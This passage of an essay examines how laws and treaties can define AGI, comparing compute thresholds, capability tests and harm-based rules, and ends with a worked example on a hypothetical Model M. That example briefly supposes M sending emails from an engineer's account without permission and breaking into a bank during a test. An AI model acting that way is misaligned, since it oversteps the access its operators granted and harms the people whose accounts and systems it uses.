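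Sinha (2026) offers a different defence in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, calling AI a "family resemblance" concept. The phrase is from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that overlapping similarities can connect the things a word covers even if they share no single feature. The legal scholar Daniel Solove applied the idea to privacy, which he treats as a cluster of different protections. Countries have privacy laws without an agreed definition of privacy, but those laws work largely by prohibiting particular acts, such as disclosing medical records without permission. The comparison therefore supports rules about the separate abilities people associate with AGI more than it supports a rule about AGI itself.

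### Defining the term for one purpose

A framework can also adopt its own definition without waiting for researchers to agree. Many tax laws, for example, treat someone who spends 183 days of the year in a country as a resident, regardless of where that person considers home.

Singapore's framework for AI agents, systems that can plan and act over several steps, states that "There is no consensus on what defines an agent" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The framework then lists common features, such as some independence in planning and acting, and bases its advice on them. This is good enough for guidance, because a company that is unsure whether its product is an agent can still follow the advice.

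The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines ASI as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can safely test for that ability, the parties must assume that any project exceeding the treaty's limits on AI development without explicit authorisation aims to create ASI. A company that broke the limits to build a harmless translation model would be presumed to be building a superintelligence. That presumption would be false, but inspectors could apply the rule without predicting what the model might do to humanity.

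Agencies can keep technical criteria up to date. Hart described how a legislature can set a general standard and leave an expert body to write detailed rules for particular industries. In the United States, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, as the Supreme Court accepted in its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Adams and colleagues argue that the decision made delegation much harder, but they go too far in claiming that Congress can no longer pass the responsibility for definitions to agencies. Leaving an agency to interpret the bare term "AGI" in a statute is risky, so it is safer for the law to require the agency to publish and revise a list of tests.

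A power to update definitions also has to be used. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold itself, but had not done so by late July 2026.

### The cost of waiting

*Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI* (2025) reports that some scholars consider it premature to regulate technologies that don't exist and may never exist. Early rules can be aimed at the wrong target. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the result "governance misspecification", in which the term used in a law stops matching the law's purpose. But waiting can also make regulation harder, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people don't understand a technology well enough to regulate it accurately,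 and by the time they do, it may be too established to change easily.

People may never agree on a definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which mix description with approval. For example, people can agree on all the facts about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art. If "intelligence" is even partly like this, better tests won't produce a consensus.

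The need to act early is still a poor reason to use the contested word, since a government in a hurry can start by regulating something it knows how to measure. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the Sanders–Casar bill and fears that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Anyone who shares that fear should care especially about drafting, because a court could read a badly written ban so narrowly that it stopped nobody.

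### Schuett's six criteria

Schuett sets out six requirements for legal definitions that can be used to compare possible triggers. A definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise and understandable. He derives these four requirements from legal principles such as proportionality and legal certainty, and adds two from good legislative practice. A definition should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort using information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

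Schuett found that flexibility was the only requirement that existing definitions of AI clearly met. The table applies his criteria to three triggers that could cover M. Such judgments are subjective, as he says of his own ratings.

| Criterion | "AGI", with no further definition | More than 10^26 training operations | Passing a specified cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids covering too much | Unknown until someone chooses a meaning | No; covers large but mediocre models | Mostly |
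| Avoids covering too little | No; misses dangerous specialised models | No; misses small distilled models | No; misses biological and other dangers |
| Precise | No | Yes, if the law says which operations count | Yes, if the law fixes the set-up and success rate |
| Understandable | A familiar word, but with many meanings | Yes, for developers | Yes, for developers and security staff |
| Practicable | No | Yes | Partly; testing takes money and skilled staff |
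| Flexible | Yes | No; better training methods make it outdated | Partly; officials must keep making the test harder |

No trigger satisfies all six. Schuett recommends combining several elements, and gives the example of a rule for facial recognition systems that are trained with a particular method and used by police. A rule for M could cover models that exceed a compute threshold and also pass a cyber test. This would exclude large models that are bad at hacking, but also the small distilled model. A rule that required only one of the two conditions would cover both kinds of model. A legislature has to decide which mistake it would rather make, because better wording can't avoid both.

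### Laws that never mention AI

The handbook by Adams and colleagues ends with a chapter titled "When Not to Define AI". Its editor Nicholas Garcia argues that a law often doesn't need the term, because fraud, discrimination and unsafe products existed before AI. He says drafters should first ask whether the law's purpose depends on identifying AI. If it doesn't, they can regulate the harm, and the law won't become outdated when the technology changes.

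He gives two historical warnings. Early American telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, so officials struggled to classify data networks when they appeared. Early internet copyright law assumed that a central company could remove infringing material. That assumption favoured large platforms over networks in which users shared files directly, though lawmakers hadn't intended to favour either design.

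Laws against hacking show the strengths and limits of this approach. If a criminal uses M to steal a bank's records, the prosecutor does not need to establish whether M is AGI. The law works less well if M breaks into the bank by itself during a test, because computer crime laws usually require a person to have intended the access. A bank may also want M tested before any break-in, and a duty to test in advance has to specify which models it covers. Garcia accepts that definitions are sometimes unavoidable, and one is needed here. But it could refer to a model's ability to break into networks rather than to its intelligence.

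### How much precision each kind of rule needs

The right amount of precision depends on what happens when someone applies the rule wrongly. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that a model is the kind a rule was meant to cover. Wrongly covering a harmless model has a cost a, and missing a dangerous one has a cost b. On average, covering the model costs (1 − p) × a, and leaving it out costs p × b. Covering it is therefore the better choice when:

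p > a / (a + b)

If a report costs a developer $100,000 to prepare and a missed warning would cost the public $10 million, officials should require the report whenever the probability that the rule covers the system is above about 1%. Criminal punishment requires a much higher probability. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the probability of guilt must be above about 91%.

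Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could reply that b includes human extinction, so even a tiny probability is enough. This is a strong argument for being able to stop a doubtful project quickly, but a weaker one for imprisoning people who couldn't have known their project was illegal. A law can allow the quick stop without imprisoning those people by letting an official order a named company to stop work on a named model, and punishing anyone who disobeys. The official can act on a broad standard, and the order specifies exactly what the company may not do. The company would need a quick appeal, since officials could abuse a broad power to issue orders.

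The formula also depends on people agreeing about which models the rule was meant for. A study mandate like section 1535 can work without that agreement, because a committee can examine several definitions at once and the worst likely result is a muddled report.

A reporting duty needs a trigger that the developer can apply alone and before the deadline. The trigger can be crude, because an unnecessary report does little harm. Compute is therefore a reasonable choice, despite its weaknesses as a measure of danger.

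The test for who must apply for a licence should be clear, because developers need to know whether it covers them. The test for granting a licence can be looser, for example whether the safeguards are adequate, because the regulator decides before the developer acts and can explain a refusal.

Contracts can use vague terms because the parties can price the risk and let an arbitrator decide what the terms mean. Both sides need a reliable procedure more than an exact definition, though people outside the contract shouldn't bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

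Criminal bans need the most precision because a person may lose their liberty, so American courts hold criminal laws to a stricter standard of clarity than civil ones. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can reduce the risk of vagueness by requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind and by listing what the law covers. It notes that the Supreme Court might have accepted a requirement to show police "credible and reliable" identification if the law had listed acceptable documents. A ban on AI could similarly list the prohibited abilities and the test for each.

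| Kind of rule | Is "AGI" enough by itself? | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Study mandate | Yes | A subject and a deadline |
| Reporting duty | No | A clear trigger, even if crude |
| Licence | No, for deciding who must apply | A clear scope, with room for judgment about safeguards |
| Contract payment | Yes, if both parties accept the risk | A named arbiter whose decision is final |
| Criminal ban | No | Listed conduct or abilities, a test for each, and proof of knowledge or intent |

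### Applying an AGI framework to Model M

A developer, regulator or lawyer can work through any AGI framework in five steps:

1. Find the operative clause, which is the sentence that requires, permits or forbids something. A title or definition doesn't create a duty by itself.
2. Separate the label from the trigger. Cross out "AGI", write its definition in its place, and see which fact would bring the duty into force.
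3. Check whether anyone can measure that fact. This may require a unit, a set-up, a comparison group and a pass mark.
4. Identify who decides first, and who can overrule that decision.
5. Record what remains undecided, and whether a test could settle it or whether someone must first choose a meaning.

Suppose M's developer has to comply with an imaginary AGI Safety Act. Clause 4 requires the developer of an "AGI-class model" to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Act defines an AGI-class model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. During a test, M sends emails from an engineer's account without permission.

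Once the developer crosses out "AGI-class model", the operative clause requires a report after a serious incident involving a model above the compute threshold. The developer would have to file the same report if Parliament renamed the whole class "super intelligence". The developer can measure the compute from its own records. M used 1.16 × 10^26 operations, so it is covered unless that estimate is at least 16% too high. The developer decides first, the regulator can ask for its calculation, and a court can settle a dispute. It is still undecided whether the emails were a "serious" incident, but that doesn't depend on the meaning of AGI. Reporting them would take little effort, so the developer should probably do it.

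Clause 9, by contrast, bans offering an AGI to the public without a licence, and defines AGI as AI that matches human performance on most cognitive tasks. If the label "AGI" were removed, the clause would still ban offering such an AI without a licence. This has the form of a trigger, but the Act doesn't list the tasks or specify which humans to compare M with.

The developer could still try to measure it by testing M on, say, 100 tasks. Suppose M matches a typical adult on 70 of them and a typical specialist on 30. M would need a licence if compared with typical adults but not if compared with specialists. A different list of tasks might change both results. The Act lets the regulator grant licences but doesn't say who determines whether a model needs one, so the developer has to decide first and risk a court disagreeing later.

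The record for clause 9 should therefore separate uncertainty about how well M performs on tasks outside the list, which more testing could reduce, from uncertainty about which people or tasks the Act refers to, which testing couldn't resolve. The developer's safest course is to ask the regulator for a written ruling, or to apply for a licence while arguing that it doesn't need one. If clause 9 were a criminal ban with no licence available, neither option would exist, and the developer would have to choose between abandoning the launch and relying on a vagueness defence.

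Some real commitments are even less complete than clause 9. OpenAI's Charter promises to help a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and without the term "AGI" the promise would not specify when it takes effect. The draft treaty is more like clause 4, because its limits would still bind a company if someone deleted every reference to superintelligence.

Parliament could fix clause 9 by having the regulator publish the tasks, the comparison group, the pass mark and the set-up. Developers could then work out whether they needed a licence, and M's developer could challenge the regulator's choices before launching the model.
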